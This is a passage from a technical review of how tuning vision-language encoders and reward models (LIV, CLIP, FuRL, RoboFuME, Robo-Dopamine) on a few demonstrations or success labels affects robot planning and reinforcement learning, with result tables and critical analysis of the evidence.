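Tuning improved every encoder in both environments, usually by far more than the reported spread. CLIP did much better when tuned with the LIV objective than with its own. The best kitchen results, which range from 15.2 to 20.0, are too close to rank those methods.

The LOREL results help separate the effect of local data from that of pretraining. On MetaWorld, LOREL without pretraining reached 47.9 percent, 18 points above frozen LIV and 7 below tuned LIV. Most of the gain there could therefore come from the local data alone. In the kitchen, which has much less data, LOREL from scratch reached 9.6 percent, less than half the success rate of tuned LIV, and starting from R3M raised this to 16.8 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute the weak result from scratch to overfitting.

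Even in the best kitchen result, the planner failed four times out of five, although it had a perfect simulator and the gripper started next to the object.

### What the planner does with the score

The reward here is the change in similarity, so the total reward for a sequence is the last similarity minus the first. All the proposed sequences start from the same frame, so the planner in effect compares only their final frames. The experiment therefore does not test whether the reward is useful at every step, which matters in reinforcement learning.

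This makes it a little surprising that the LIV objective does better than matching, since matching concentrates on final frames. The reason may be that few of the 128 proposals finish the task, so the planner mostly ranks unfinished attempts. Those attempts look like the middle of a demonstration, where matching does not order the frames.

Ma and colleagues also replaced the kitchen instructions with random ones. If the reward depends on the instruction, it should then stop leading to success at the original task.

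| Reward | Correct instruction | Random instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, frozen | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| LIV, tuned | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| R3M, frozen | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| R3M, tuned | 16.1 | 0.0 |

Frozen R3M did at least as well with the wrong instruction. It was trained to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, which usually differ more, so it favours any action that visibly changes the scene. In a kitchen where the gripper starts beside the microwave, such an action sometimes opens the door. R3M's rise from 8.8 to 16.1 percent understates what tuning contributed, because the instruction played no part in the first figure. It also played no part in frozen LIV's 1.3 percent.

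In another test on MetaWorld, the planner refined its proposals three times instead of once. Success rose from 55.2 to 57.8 percent with tuned LIV and from 47.9 to 55.4 percent with LOREL, but fell from 18.2 to 14.7 percent with frozen CLIP. Ma and colleagues attribute the fall to the stronger search exploiting errors in the reward. That is possible, but the fall is smaller than the spread in the main table. Frozen LIV also improved with more search, and CLIP tuned with the LIV objective fell by about a point, so the test does not show that tuning protects a reward from exploitation.

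### Imitation results measure something else

The *LIV* paper also has results for imitation learning, and it is easy to confuse them with evidence about rewards. There, a small policy network takes the embeddings of the current image and the instruction as input and learns to copy the demonstrated actions. The encoder only supplies features, and nobody computes a reward. These are the success rates in percent:

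| Tuning objective | CLIP, FrankaKitchen | LIV, FrankaKitchen | CLIP, MetaWorld | LIV, MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 22.0 | 29.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| LIV objective | 26.8 | 32.3 | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| Matching only | 14.0 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Value learning on images only | 14.8 | 17.3 | 30.0 | 20.3 |

In the kitchen, tuning with only one half of the objective reduced success by a third to a half. Ma and colleagues again attribute this to overfitting to the small dataset. They argue that the two halves constrain each other, which would explain why tuning with both avoids this problem.

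Imitation and planning results can conflict. Tuning CLIP with matching alone raised its planning success on MetaWorld from 18.2 to 30.7 percent but lowered its imitation success from 19.4 to 16.4 percent. In the kitchen, LIV had the best features of the frozen encoders for imitation but was almost useless as a reward. Tuning it with the full objective added 19 points to planning but only 3 to imitation, which is within the spread.

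A likely reason is that the policy network can reweight the features in any way that helps it copy the actions. A goal-similarity reward can't reweight them because it uses a fixed cosine, so a task-relevant difference in the embedding is lost if it barely affects the cosine. Few-shot tuning may therefore help rewards more than imitation results suggest.

Ma and colleagues also tried combining matching with a simpler loss that pulls together frames close in time, and the result depended heavily on how the two were weighted. A weight of 0.5 on the time-based loss worked best in the kitchen, but training on MetaWorld broke down at 0.3 and above. The LIV objective needed no such weight, which helps someone with a few demonstrations, who has little spare data for comparing settings.

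On a real robot that puts toy fruit into containers, policies with frozen LIV features succeeded 46 percent of the time, and tuning raised that rate by more than 40 percent in relative terms. Ma and colleagues plotted reward curves for the real robot before and after tuning, but they did not use those rewards to choose the robot's actions.

### How many demonstrations the tuning used

The kitchen dataset has 50 demonstrations per task, slightly more than is usual for few-shot adaptation. Tuning ran for 10,000 steps with 64 clips per step, so it used each of the 250 demonstrations about 2,560 times on average, usually as different sub-clips.

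The MetaWorld dataset is 80 times as large and contains no demonstrations. In each of its 50,000 short episodes, a robot moved at random, and a program with access to the simulator's true state recorded which tasks the robot happened to complete. The rise from 29.7 to 55.2 percent is good evidence for in-domain tuning, but weak evidence about tuning with a handful of examples.

Ma and colleagues varied the number of kitchen demonstrations only for imitation. The table gives success rates in percent with CLIP features:

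| Demonstrations per task | CLIP, frozen | CLIP, tuned with the LIV objective |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 22.0 |
| 20 | 12.7 | 30.7 |
| 50 | 22.0 | 33.0 |

Ten demonstrations with tuned features worked as well as 50 with frozen features. The number of demonstrations limits both the tuning and the policy's training data, so the improvement down each column comes partly from training the policy on more data. The last entry differs from the 26.8 percent the paper gives elsewhere for what appears to be the same experiment, so differences of a few points are not reliable. The study has no matching table for planning, so it doesn't show whether a reward tuned on 10 kitchen demonstrations would have kept most of the gain.

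The study also doesn't show whether tuning made the encoders worse outside the domain they were tuned on. In FrankaKitchen, the tuning and test tasks are the same five tasks in the same simulated room. MetaWorld's six test instructions name tasks that its random episodes also cover. Ma and colleagues did not test a tuned encoder in another kitchen, on another robot or on the human videos from its pretraining. A tuned LIV encoder could therefore have reached 20.0 percent in FrankaKitchen even if it no longer worked anywhere else.

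### Later tests with five demonstrations per task

Two later studies ran the missing tests when they used LIV as a baseline. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tuned a separate LIV encoder on only five demonstrations for each of eight MetaWorld tasks. They then scored new recordings of the same task, first under the original conditions and then with one thing changed. The table gives the rank correlation between score and time in successful attempts. It also gives the correlation between the encoder's ranking of attempts and the simulator reward's ranking, for a mixture of successful, partly successful and random attempts.

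| Test recordings | Order of frames: frozen | Order of frames: tuned | Ranking of attempts: frozen | Ranking of attempts: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | −0.13 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Object and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.13 | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.39 |
| Camera rotated by 30° | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Object colour and size changed | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

The tuned encoder orders frames less accurately under every change, which Xu and colleagues describe as visual overfitting. But it still does far better than the frozen encoder in every row, and its ranking of attempts barely worsens. Tuning on five demonstrations gave an improvement that persisted under moderate changes to the scene. The frozen encoder's scores were close to zero throughout, so tuning did not sacrifice any useful generality on these images.

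A correlation of 0.42 is still modest when a third of the attempts are random movements. Xu and colleagues did better with the same five demonstrations by tracking how the objects move and having a language model write a short program that scores the motion. This reward scored 0.97 for order and 0.80 for ranking. When they replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same motion data, order rose to 0.99 but ranking fell to 0.60. Again, a nearly perfect score for order came with worse recognition of failure.

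Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, set a harder test by scoring tasks the encoder had not been tuned on. They tuned one LIV encoder on five demonstrations for each of 20 MetaWorld tasks and tested it on 17 others, such as closing a door after tuning on opening one. Tuning raised the correlation with time from −0.04 to 0.55, and the correlation for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from −0.32 to 0.47. The tuned encoder was sensitive to wording, though. Its correlation with time averaged 0.27 over several phrasings of each instruction and varied more between phrasings than any other method's.

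On a real two-armed robot, tuning had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues tuned LIV on 15 tasks, again with five demonstrations each, and tested it on five others. Two measures of the scores' correlation with time fell from just above 0.2 with the frozen encoder to below −0.1, so scores on the new tasks tended to drop as the robot made progress.

Five test tasks are weak evidence, but the result fits the simulated ones. LIV's pretraining videos show real kitchens, so the frozen encoder could judge real scenes to some extent but MetaWorld scenes hardly at all. Tuning may do little harm where the frozen encoder does not work at all, but substantial harm where it partly works. The feature distortion seen in image classifiers would have this effect.

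Zhang and colleagues kept the encoders frozen in their method, partly because fine-tuning had sometimes hurt generalisation in early experiments. They trained a small network on top that reads a sequence of frames, and they made artificial failures by playing parts of the demonstrations backwards. With the same 100 MetaWorld demonstrations, their method scored 0.64 for order and 0.76 for ranking on the 17 new tasks, while tuned LIV scored 0.55 and 0.47. The two methods also differ in their encoders, use of memory and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing.

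They also trained a version with about 356,000 recordings of other robots, then removed the 100 local demonstrations to see what these contributed. The correlation with time (VOC) on new tasks barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.77, but the score for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. Here, a few demonstrations per task hardly improved how well the reward followed the order of frames, but they accounted for most of its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, which a comparison based only on VOC would have missed.

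### Whether the objective explains the gains

The 2023 results suggest that the LIV objective is unusually good for tuning an encoder. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying different objectives to the same encoder, a CLIP-like model called SigLIP2. They tuned it with LoRA on three demonstrations for each of 44 MetaWorld tasks and tested it on three other tasks. One measure was how often the encoder picked the better of two frames from random and clumsy attempts, where guessing gives 50 percent.

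| Objective | Better frame picked (%) | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 46.9 | −0.18 |
| LIV | 52.1 | 0.34 |
| R3M (simplified) | 66.4 | 0.61 |
| Triplet loss | 68.9 | 0.63 |

The triplet loss is much simpler than the others. For an instruction $l$, an early frame $o_i$ and a later frame $o_j$, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; c(o_i,l) - c(o_j,l) + 0.3\big)$$

so training stops adjusting a pair once the later frame scores at least 0.3 higher. It did best on average, while the LIV objective was barely better than guessing at picking the better frame. All the objectives did poorly on opening a door, for which VOC stayed near zero or below when the scores from three camera views were averaged.

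The comparison is not entirely fair to LIV. Roy and colleagues kept the sentence version of the value term, which Ma and colleagues had dropped for tuning. They also found LIV's objective unstable and had to cut its learning rate to a tenth of the rate for the other objectives. Ma and colleagues used the same reduced rate in the *LIV* paper, but they were updating all the weights, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate. Even so, tuning with any of the objectives raised both averages above those of the frozen encoder on tasks outside the tuning set. The evidence that tuning helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular way of tuning.

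### Frozen LIV since 2023

Better pretraining could reduce the need to tune. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *DecisionNCE*, argue that LIV learns from short stretches of video and so misses progress over the whole task. They pretrained encoders on human videos, using clips of random length and an objective that compares how much progress different clips show towards an instruction. A planner can use the encoders' scores as a reward without any tuning.

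By late 2026, frozen LIV was far behind newer models. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) scored 17 models on recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, without adapting them. LIV came 13th with an overall score of 5.7, while the leading robot reward model scored 53.0 and the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 48.3. A user choosing a reward today would probably start from one of these much larger models, so LIV's large gains from tuning are a poor guide to how much a stronger model would gain.

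## Reinforcement learning with rewards fitted to success labels

Demonstrations mostly give an encoder examples of success. An agent in training also produces failures, and labeling which attempts succeeded makes it possible to adapt the reward while the policy learns. Training a policy is a harder test of a reward than planning, because the agent needs useful scores throughout an attempt and keeps visiting new states.

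### A frozen reward can be worse than none

Fu and colleagues tested their method, FuRL, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as pressing a button, opening a door and pushing a puck. They trained each agent for a million steps and repeated each task five times. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Reward and training | Success |
|---|---|
| Frozen similarity only | 0 |
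| Sparse reward only | 37 |
| Sparse reward and frozen LIV similarity | 28 |
| The same, with two agents taking turns | 54 |
| FuRL without a goal image | 70 |
| FuRL | 76 |

The first row gives results for the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, which rewards the agent only for similarity to a sentence. It solved none of the tasks, with or without their neutral baseline sentence.

Adding the frozen LIV similarity to the sparse reward lowered success from 37 to 28 percent. Success at opening the door fell from 50 percent to zero because, as described earlier, the agent parked its gripper where it should end up and never touched the handle. Opening a window fell from 80 to 40 percent, while reaching for a point rose from 60 to 80. The average covers only 50 runs, so the gap of 9 points amounts to four or five of them. (The 50 percent is odd, since each of the five runs counts as a success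 or a failure, which allows only multiples of 20.)

The harm from frozen similarity also depends on the encoder. With frozen CLIP in place of LIV, the average was 38 percent, about the same as with the sparse reward alone.

A later experiment in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of reward, one learned from a vision-language model's judgments. Adding this reward directly to the sparse reward helped on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. A potential-based version sped up learning on all five. Potential-based shaping limits the damage from a bad score, while FuRL tries to correct the score.

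### How FuRL corrects the score

FuRL trains two small networks on top of a frozen LIV encoder. It multiplies the cosine similarity between their outputs by 0.05 and adds the result to the sparse reward. A much larger weight distracts the agent from the task reward, and a smaller one can slow learning.

The two networks learn from pairs of frames, using a ranking loss like the triplet loss from the planning experiments but with a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

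After the first success, the pairs consist of frames from successes and frames from failures, or later frames of a success and frames ten steps earlier. A cosine ranges from −1 to 1, which leaves room for at most 20 gaps of 0.1, so an attempt longer than 200 steps can't meet the 0.1 margin throughout. Training with this loss can still put the frames in the right order, which is mainly what the agent needs.

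The success labels apply to whole attempts, so the first kind of pair is crude. Even the opening frame of a successful attempt, when the arm has barely moved, must score higher than every frame of a failed one. The finer ordering has to come from the pairs within a successful attempt.

Before the first success, FuRL ranks frames from failed attempts by how close their frozen image embeddings are to that of a goal image. Training on this ranking makes image-text similarity follow image-image similarity. This can correct poor alignment between images and text, but errors in the image embeddings remain in the reward until the first success.

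To find that success, Fu and colleagues train a second agent on the sparse reward alone. The two agents take turns within an attempt, switching every 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and both learn from everything either one does. If the first agent holds its gripper in a high-scoring spot, the second gets no reward for keeping it there. They stop taking turns once they have collected 2,500 frames from successful attempts.

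### How much of the gain comes from adaptation

Turn-taking with an unadapted reward raised success by 26 percentage points, from 28 to 54 percent. Training the two small networks added another 22 points, 16 from the success labels and 6 from the goal image. The 6 points represent only three runs out of 50, two of them on pushing the puck.

These gains depend on each other. Without turn-taking, the full method failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door because it never found a success to learn from. The 22 points therefore measure what adaptation adds when exploration already works. The comparisons also don't include two turn-taking agents that both use only the sparse reward, so it is unclear whether the frozen similarity contributed anything to the 54 percent.

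Fu and colleagues also passed LIV's embeddings through small, untrained networks with random weights. The success rate was 24 percent, compared with 28 percent for unmodified LIV, so LIV's pretrained match between images and sentences helped very little on these tasks. The pretrained features were still useful, since a variant of FuRL without them did worse than the full method. That variant did better than the sparse reward alone, so some of the benefit evidently comes from the labels and the ranking loss, whatever features the networks use.

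The method also works with CLIP, raising success from 38 to 70 percent. The compared conditions differ in exploration as well as reward, so the 32-point gain is not all due to adaptation.

In the main experiment, the goal stayed in the same place throughout a run. When it moved between attempts, the sparse reward alone reached 49.8 percent, turn-taking 57.4 and FuRL 64.6. Adaptation then added about 7 points, roughly the spread between runs, instead of 22. Success at pushing the puck fell from 80 to 6 percent. Fu and colleagues note that the arm sometimes hides the puck or the goal from the camera, and they used one fixed goal image even though the goals moved. The networks may also have an easier task with a fixed goal, because they need to learn what success looks like in only one place.

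FuRL trains few parameters, but it is not few-shot in its use of labels, because the sparse reward labels every attempt over a million steps and the networks keep training on those labels. A simulator provides these labels automatically, but on a real robot somebody would have to build a success sensor or watch every attempt. Fu and colleagues also trained separate networks for each task and tested them only on that task, so we can't tell from the results whether the adapted reward lost generality.

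The need for successes becomes a serious problem on harder tasks. Luo and colleagues found that FuRL was severely hampered on their simulated humanoid, probably because the agent rarely completed a task well enough to provide training data.

### A success classifier on a real robot

Another way to use success labels is to collect them before training and fit a classifier, which then supplies the sparse reward. Yang, Mark and colleagues did this in RoboFuME (*Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy*, 2023). They started with MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, and asked it questions such as whether the cabbage was in the sink. The reward was 1 if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". They tuned the model because they found its zero-shot answers unsatisfactory.

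The tuning data for each task included 50 demonstrations of the task, 50 of undoing it, and fewer than 20 recordings of failures. Yang and colleagues labelled the last three frames of each demonstration "yes" and all earlier frames "no". They also used demonstrations of other tasks from the public BridgeData collection, using about 1,000 of them to train the policy for each target task.

The robot then practised by itself for 30,000 steps, or two to four hours, alternating between doing the task and undoing it. A person only occasionally reset the scene. The table shows success rates in percent over 20 trials, except for sweeping, where it shows the share of candies the robot moved to the right place.

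| Task | Copying demonstrations | RoboFuME before practice | RoboFuME after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a block with a cloth | 45 | 60 | 80 |
| Fold a cloth | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| Sweep candies | 31 | 47 | 66 |
| Put a lid on a pot | 60 | 40 | 95 |
| Move a pot to a rack | 45 | 35 | 55 |

Practice improved every task, and the average rose from 50 to 76 percent. The robot experiments did not test an untuned reward, so they show that the tuned classifier was good enough to learn from, but not how much the tuning helped. Yang and colleagues compared rewards in a simulated task, where the policy improved with the tuned MiniGPT-4 but not with a frozen VIP encoder or a small network trained from scratch on the same data. Pretraining and local data both seem to matter, though VIP is a different model from MiniGPT-4 and no tuned version of it was tested.

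The classifier performed poorly on the robot's own attempts. On the cloth-covering task, it wrongly rewarded 6.3 percent of failed states and missed 80.9 percent of successful ones. Only 15.3 percent of the states it rewarded were real successes. These rates imply that about 5.6 percent of states were successes and that the classifier was right about 89 percent of the time. A classifier that always predicted failure would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

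Yang and colleagues argue that the low rate of false positives matters most, because a policy can exploit a false success, while a missed one only slows learning. This is reasonable, but when success is rare, even a low rate produces more false rewards than true ones. The policy's success rate still rose from 60 to 80 percent, probably in part because training also penalised it for straying from the demonstrations. Without this penalty, its behaviour got worse over time. The rewards were more accurate for cloth folding, where 92 percent went to real successes.

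### Five demonstrations, and a test that is too easy

Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, tried the same model with far less data. Each demonstration supplied three success images from its end and five "failure" images from earlier, so five demonstrations gave 40 images. Luo measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, for which guessing gives 50 percent.

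| Demonstrations used for tuning | Sweep a cloth | Stack cups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 56 |
| 5 | 92 | 94 |
| 10 | 86 | 91 |
| 25 | 95 | 97 |

This is a few-shot result, and the gain is large. The dip at ten demonstrations is probably noise, since the test had only 100 images.

But the failures in this test are early frames of successful demonstrations, so the model only has to tell the end of a demonstration from its beginning and middle, not recognise a failed attempt. Accuracy may be much lower on the robot's own attempts. For RoboFuME, the error rates that Yang and colleagues report on such attempts work out to a balanced accuracy of 56 percent for covering the block, 70 percent for folding the cloth and 56 percent for moving the pot. The tasks, robots and tuning data also differ, so the type of failure may not explain the whole gap. Still, a score above 90 percent on demonstration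 frames is weak evidence that a classifier will be reliable during training.

Luo's classifier also had trouble with new conditions. Changes to the test images, such as rotation, blur and different brightness, lowered its accuracy from 95 to 75 percent, though all the extra errors were missed successes, the safer kind of error. Rewording the question lowered accuracy by only 1 point. On the cloth task, tuning on 25 local demonstrations gave 95 percent accuracy, while tuning on 400 demonstrations from BridgeData, which came from a different laboratory, gave 52 percent. Combining the two sets gave 90 percent.

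### How tuned classifiers cope with unseen conditions

The largest study of this question is *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* by Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on videos that people had labelled as successes or failures. They updated the vision layers and froze the language layers.

In one test, a robot arm had six tasks: inserting gears of three sizes into a basket and taking them out. Du and colleagues had about 100,000 labelled episodes. They compared one Flamingo model for all six tasks with six small image networks, each pretrained on ImageNet and then tuned for one task. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the six tasks.

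| Test | Small networks | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 98.3 | 89.7 |
| A different camera | 65.7 | 83.8 |
| Extra objects in the basket | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Same conditions, only 100–200 training episodes per task | 84.4 | 83.4 |

The small networks were clearly better when conditions stayed the same as in tuning. With a different camera, three of the six fell almost to chance, while Flamingo lost about 6 points on average. Broad pretraining made the tuned model much less dependent on the conditions it was tuned in. It did not make Flamingo better overall when labels were scarce, although Flamingo did better on the three insertion tasks.

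New tasks were much harder than new camera angles. In a simulated house, Du and colleagues tuned Flamingo on nearly 547,000 labelled attempts at instructions such as "bring me the book from the living room". The tuned model scored 83.4 percent on new attempts and 85.0 percent on attempts by new agents, close to the 88 percent people reach. On new tasks it scored 59.3 percent, while a specialised network trained on the same data scored 49.9 percent. Untuned Flamingo was at chance on all three tests. On everyday videos of people, tuning gave 99 percent on the training videos but 62 percent on new ones, so most of what the model learned from the training videos did not carry over. Putting four examples in the prompt gave 52 percent.

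The result for new agents is encouraging for reinforcement learning, where behaviour changes constantly, but those agents were not optimising against this classifier. Neither was the policy in Du and colleagues' own test, which was trained to copy demonstrations that the classifier had picked out as successful. At inserting a large gear, the policy succeeded 30 percent of the time with Flamingo's choices and 33 percent with the small network's, although the small network was 4 points more accurate. A few wrong labels do little damage to a policy that only copies demonstrations, so the test provides little evidence about how the classifier would perform with a policy that searches for reward.

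### Asking people to compare attempts

Success labels are uninformative early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, but a person can still say which of two failed attempts came closer to success. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) adapt a reward from such comparisons and use LIV to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make.

As in FuRL, they keep LIV frozen and train small layers on top. The agent's actual reward comes from a separate network, which learns from comparisons between pairs of 50-step clips. If that network gives the two clips total rewards $R_0$ and $R_1$, it predicts that the second is better with probability

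$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}$$

LIV first labels each pair by comparing the clips' total similarity to the instruction. The system then measures the disagreement between this label and the reward network's prediction. Suppose $R_0 = 2$ and $R_1 = 3$, so that $P$ is 0.73. The disagreement is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if LIV labels the second clip as better, and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if it labels the first as better. The system accepts labels with low disagreement and reverses those with very high disagreement. People label some of the pairs in between, and their labels train both the reward network and the layers on LIV.

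On five Meta-World tasks, the results with 1,000 human comparisons were as good as those of PEBBLE, an established method that uses no vision-language model, with 2,000. LIV's labels alone did not lead to meaningful success, even with the filtering. Without human comparisons, the reward network learns LIV's mistakes, so the filter has no independent standard for detecting them.

The adapted layers were also useful on related tasks. After adaptation on closing a door, 500 new comparisons matched PEBBLE's results with 2,000 on closing a drawer, and the same was true for moving from closing a window to opening it. The 500 exclude the comparisons already used on the first task, so the reduction only helps someone who wants both tasks. A thousand comparisons is still far more than a few dozen, but one person could provide them.

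### When the policy outgrows its labels

The human comparisons in this system come from early in training, when the policy is weak. Ghosh and colleagues therefore add a second training signal that needs no labels. A linear layer is trained to predict the robot's action between two neighbouring frames from their adapted embeddings. Without this signal, success rose at first and then declined. They argue that the policy had reached states unlike those people had compared, and that learning how actions change the scene helps the reward generalise to new states.

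The other option is to keep collecting labels. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model on a policy's own attempts, labelled only as successes or failures. The model learns to predict the probability $p_t$ that an attempt will succeed, given what has happened so far. The target is 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end of an attempt. At every earlier step, the target is the model's own prediction one step later, so information about the outcome spreads backwards through the attempt. If three in four attempts succeed once the robot has grasped the handle, the prediction at the grasp should settle at 0.75.

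The reward is $p_t - 1$, a penalty that shrinks as success becomes more likely. The agent therefore receives a negative reward for every step it stays in a promising state, whereas a raw similarity reward would be positive there.

The probability of success from a given position depends on the policy's skill, which is a reason to update the reward model as the policy improves. On real robots, updating raised success by 20 to 26 percent over the starting policy. In conditions unlike those of the training data, success was 15 to 20 percent higher with updates than with the same reward model left fixed. Part of the gain from adaptation therefore comes from continued updates, which a single round of tuning on a few demonstrations doesn't include.

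### Adapting the encoder without success labels

Some of an encoder's faults are unrelated to success. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's embeddings of Meta-World images cluster more by camera position than by task. They corrected this by fine-tuning on 500 images of random robot movements, which the simulator rendered from several camera positions. They used no demonstrations or success labels.

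Zhou and colleagues start with two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one meant to represent the scene and the other the viewpoint. A decoder receives the scene code of one image and the viewpoint code of another, and is trained to generate the first scene from the second viewpoint. The simulator can supply the correct image. The output matches it only if each code contains its own kind of information, so the scene encoder learns to leave out the viewpoint. Another loss term keeps scene codes close to the matching task sentences. After training, they discard the viewpoint encoder.

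The rest of the method changes how the reward uses the embeddings. It splits each task into stages, each with its own sentence and goal image. It also shrinks differences that don't lie in the direction from start to goal, much as goal-baseline regularisation does. It then compares each score with a threshold based on the first 10,000 steps of training, so that frames with an ordinary score earn little. The agent also receives the sparse reward.

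On eight Meta-World tasks, MARVL learned faster and reached higher success rates than FuRL, frozen LIV or turn-taking alone. It matched the simulator's hand-written reward on button pressing and window closing, and beat it on pushing and door opening. MARVL also gets a goal image for every stage, so the comparison with FuRL doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning method. Using an image generator to supply these images made learning faster on average but less steady. A version of MARVL with untuned CLIP did consistently worse, which is better evidence that tuning helps. Removing the stages or the projection slowed learning without lowering the final success rate.

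Zhou and colleagues also moved the tuned encoder to Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot and visual appearance, without further tuning. Success stayed high, while the version with untuned CLIP did much worse. This is one of the few cases in which tuning made a reward encoder more general. That makes sense, because learning to ignore the camera position is useful in any scene, unlike learning the appearance of one particular open drawer. Both environments simulate a single arm at a table, so this is a fairly limited test of transfer.

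### A frozen judge with local examples

Yang and colleagues tuned MiniGPT-4 because it could not judge success without tuning, but much stronger models now exist. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen GPT-5.5 to judge success. On the paper's test images of a tap-closing task, GPT-5.5 classified 42 percent correctly when given only the current image, and all of them correctly when also given the first frame of the attempt and a picture of the finished task.

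The picture of success comes from a video generator tuned with LoRA on three to five expert videos. At the start of each attempt, it generates a video of the task being completed from that starting position. A small encoder, trained on the same expert videos, compares the agent's frames with the end of the generated video. If no frame comes close, the attempt earns no success reward and GPT-5.5 is not called. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 judges the closest frame. The agent also earns a smaller reward for following the generated video.

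On 12 Meta-World tasks, with policies trained from scratch, this method beat five reward-model baselines. One baseline, Robo-Dopamine, was a general reward model tuned on the same three to five videos. Tuning improved it on some tasks and made it worse on others, such as closing a door. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few similar successes are not enough to tune a model that has to score every frame. Their method also had the advantage of a reward for following the video, and it learned much more slowly without that reward, so its better results cannot be attributed entirely to the frozen judge.

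The judge's accuracy also depends heavily on its input. GPT-5.5 recognised all successes when the robot's arm was in a similar position to the arm in the expert frames, but only 20 percent when the positions were very different. An open model with 8 billion parameters was a much weaker judge. Although the judge is frozen, the method is not strict zero-shot use, because it relies on a generator and an encoder fitted to a few local videos.

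## Robot learning with general reward models adapted from a few demonstrations

Since 2025, researchers have adapted general reward models, which already score progress for many robots and tasks, instead of training CLIP or LIV to recognize progress in one particular kitchen. They correct the general model using one to twenty recorded attempts at the new task, then keep it fixed while a policy learns from its scores.

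### Progress relative to what remains

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a general reward model on about 3,400 hours of video of real robots, simulated robots and human hands, covering more than 350 tasks. The model receives the task instruction, pictures of the start and of the finished task, and camera views of the scene before and after some change. It outputs a "hop", which measures how much of the remaining work the change completed.

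The labels start from keyframes that people mark at the boundaries between sub-tasks. The training program takes the same number of frames from each sub-task and numbers them in order, so that the progress $\Phi$ runs from 0 to 1. Each sub-task therefore counts equally, however long it lasts. The hop from state $p$ to state $q$ is

$$H(p,q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q \text{ comes later} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q \text{ comes earlier} \end{cases}$$

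Going from 0.6 to 0.8 completes half of the remaining progress, so the hop is 0.5. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 covers the same distance but completes only a quarter of what remained, so the hop is 0.25. Slipping back from 0.8 to 0.6 loses a quarter of what the robot had achieved, so the hop is −0.25. This scaling prevents errors from pushing the total out of range, because even the largest possible hop, 1, takes any estimate exactly to 1. If a model predicted plain gains instead, an estimate of 0.9 followed by a predicted gain of 0.2 would give 1.1.

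Errors can still accumulate as the system adds up hops. Tan and colleagues therefore make two more estimates, one from the hop between the starting picture and the current view and one from the hop between the goal picture and the current view, and average all three.

To adapt to a new task, the model trains on pairs of frames from one recorded demonstration, minimising the squared error of its predicted hops. One demonstration provides many training examples, since 50 frames make 2,450 ordered pairs. Pairs in reverse order resemble a task being undone, but none of them shows a real failure.

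### What one demonstration added

The main test covered eight tasks on real robots, such as fitting a block onto pegs, folding a towel and capping a pen. A person could step in to correct the policy during training. After about 150 attempts, or an hour of practice, the policy with the dense reward had an average success rate of 95.2 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for a method with a sparse reward. In simulation, the final rates were almost equal, at 81.0 and 79.9 percent, but the policy with the dense reward needed 395 episodes instead of 560 to get most of the way to its final rate.

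On three of the real tasks, Tan and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0 |
| Without the one-demonstration adaptation | 63.2 |
| Step-by-step estimate only | 70.0 |
| Comparison with the start only | 65.7 |
| Comparison with the goal only | 62.5 |
| Without potential-based shaping | 41.3 |

The second row is the most direct evidence so far that few-shot adaptation of a reward helps a real robot learn, because it compares the same reward model with and without one demonstration. Without the demonstration, the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones, and the robot learned less well. The result covers only three tasks and has no error margins. The pretraining data also included videos that the team had recorded to match its own experimental set-ups, so even the unadapted model had some exposure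 to the laboratory's conditions. In another laboratory, the model would have more errors to correct, but a single demonstration might not be enough to correct them.

In the table, relying on only one of the three progress estimates lowered performance by 15 to 22.5 points, about as much as skipping adaptation, and dropping the shaping formula lowered it by twice as much.

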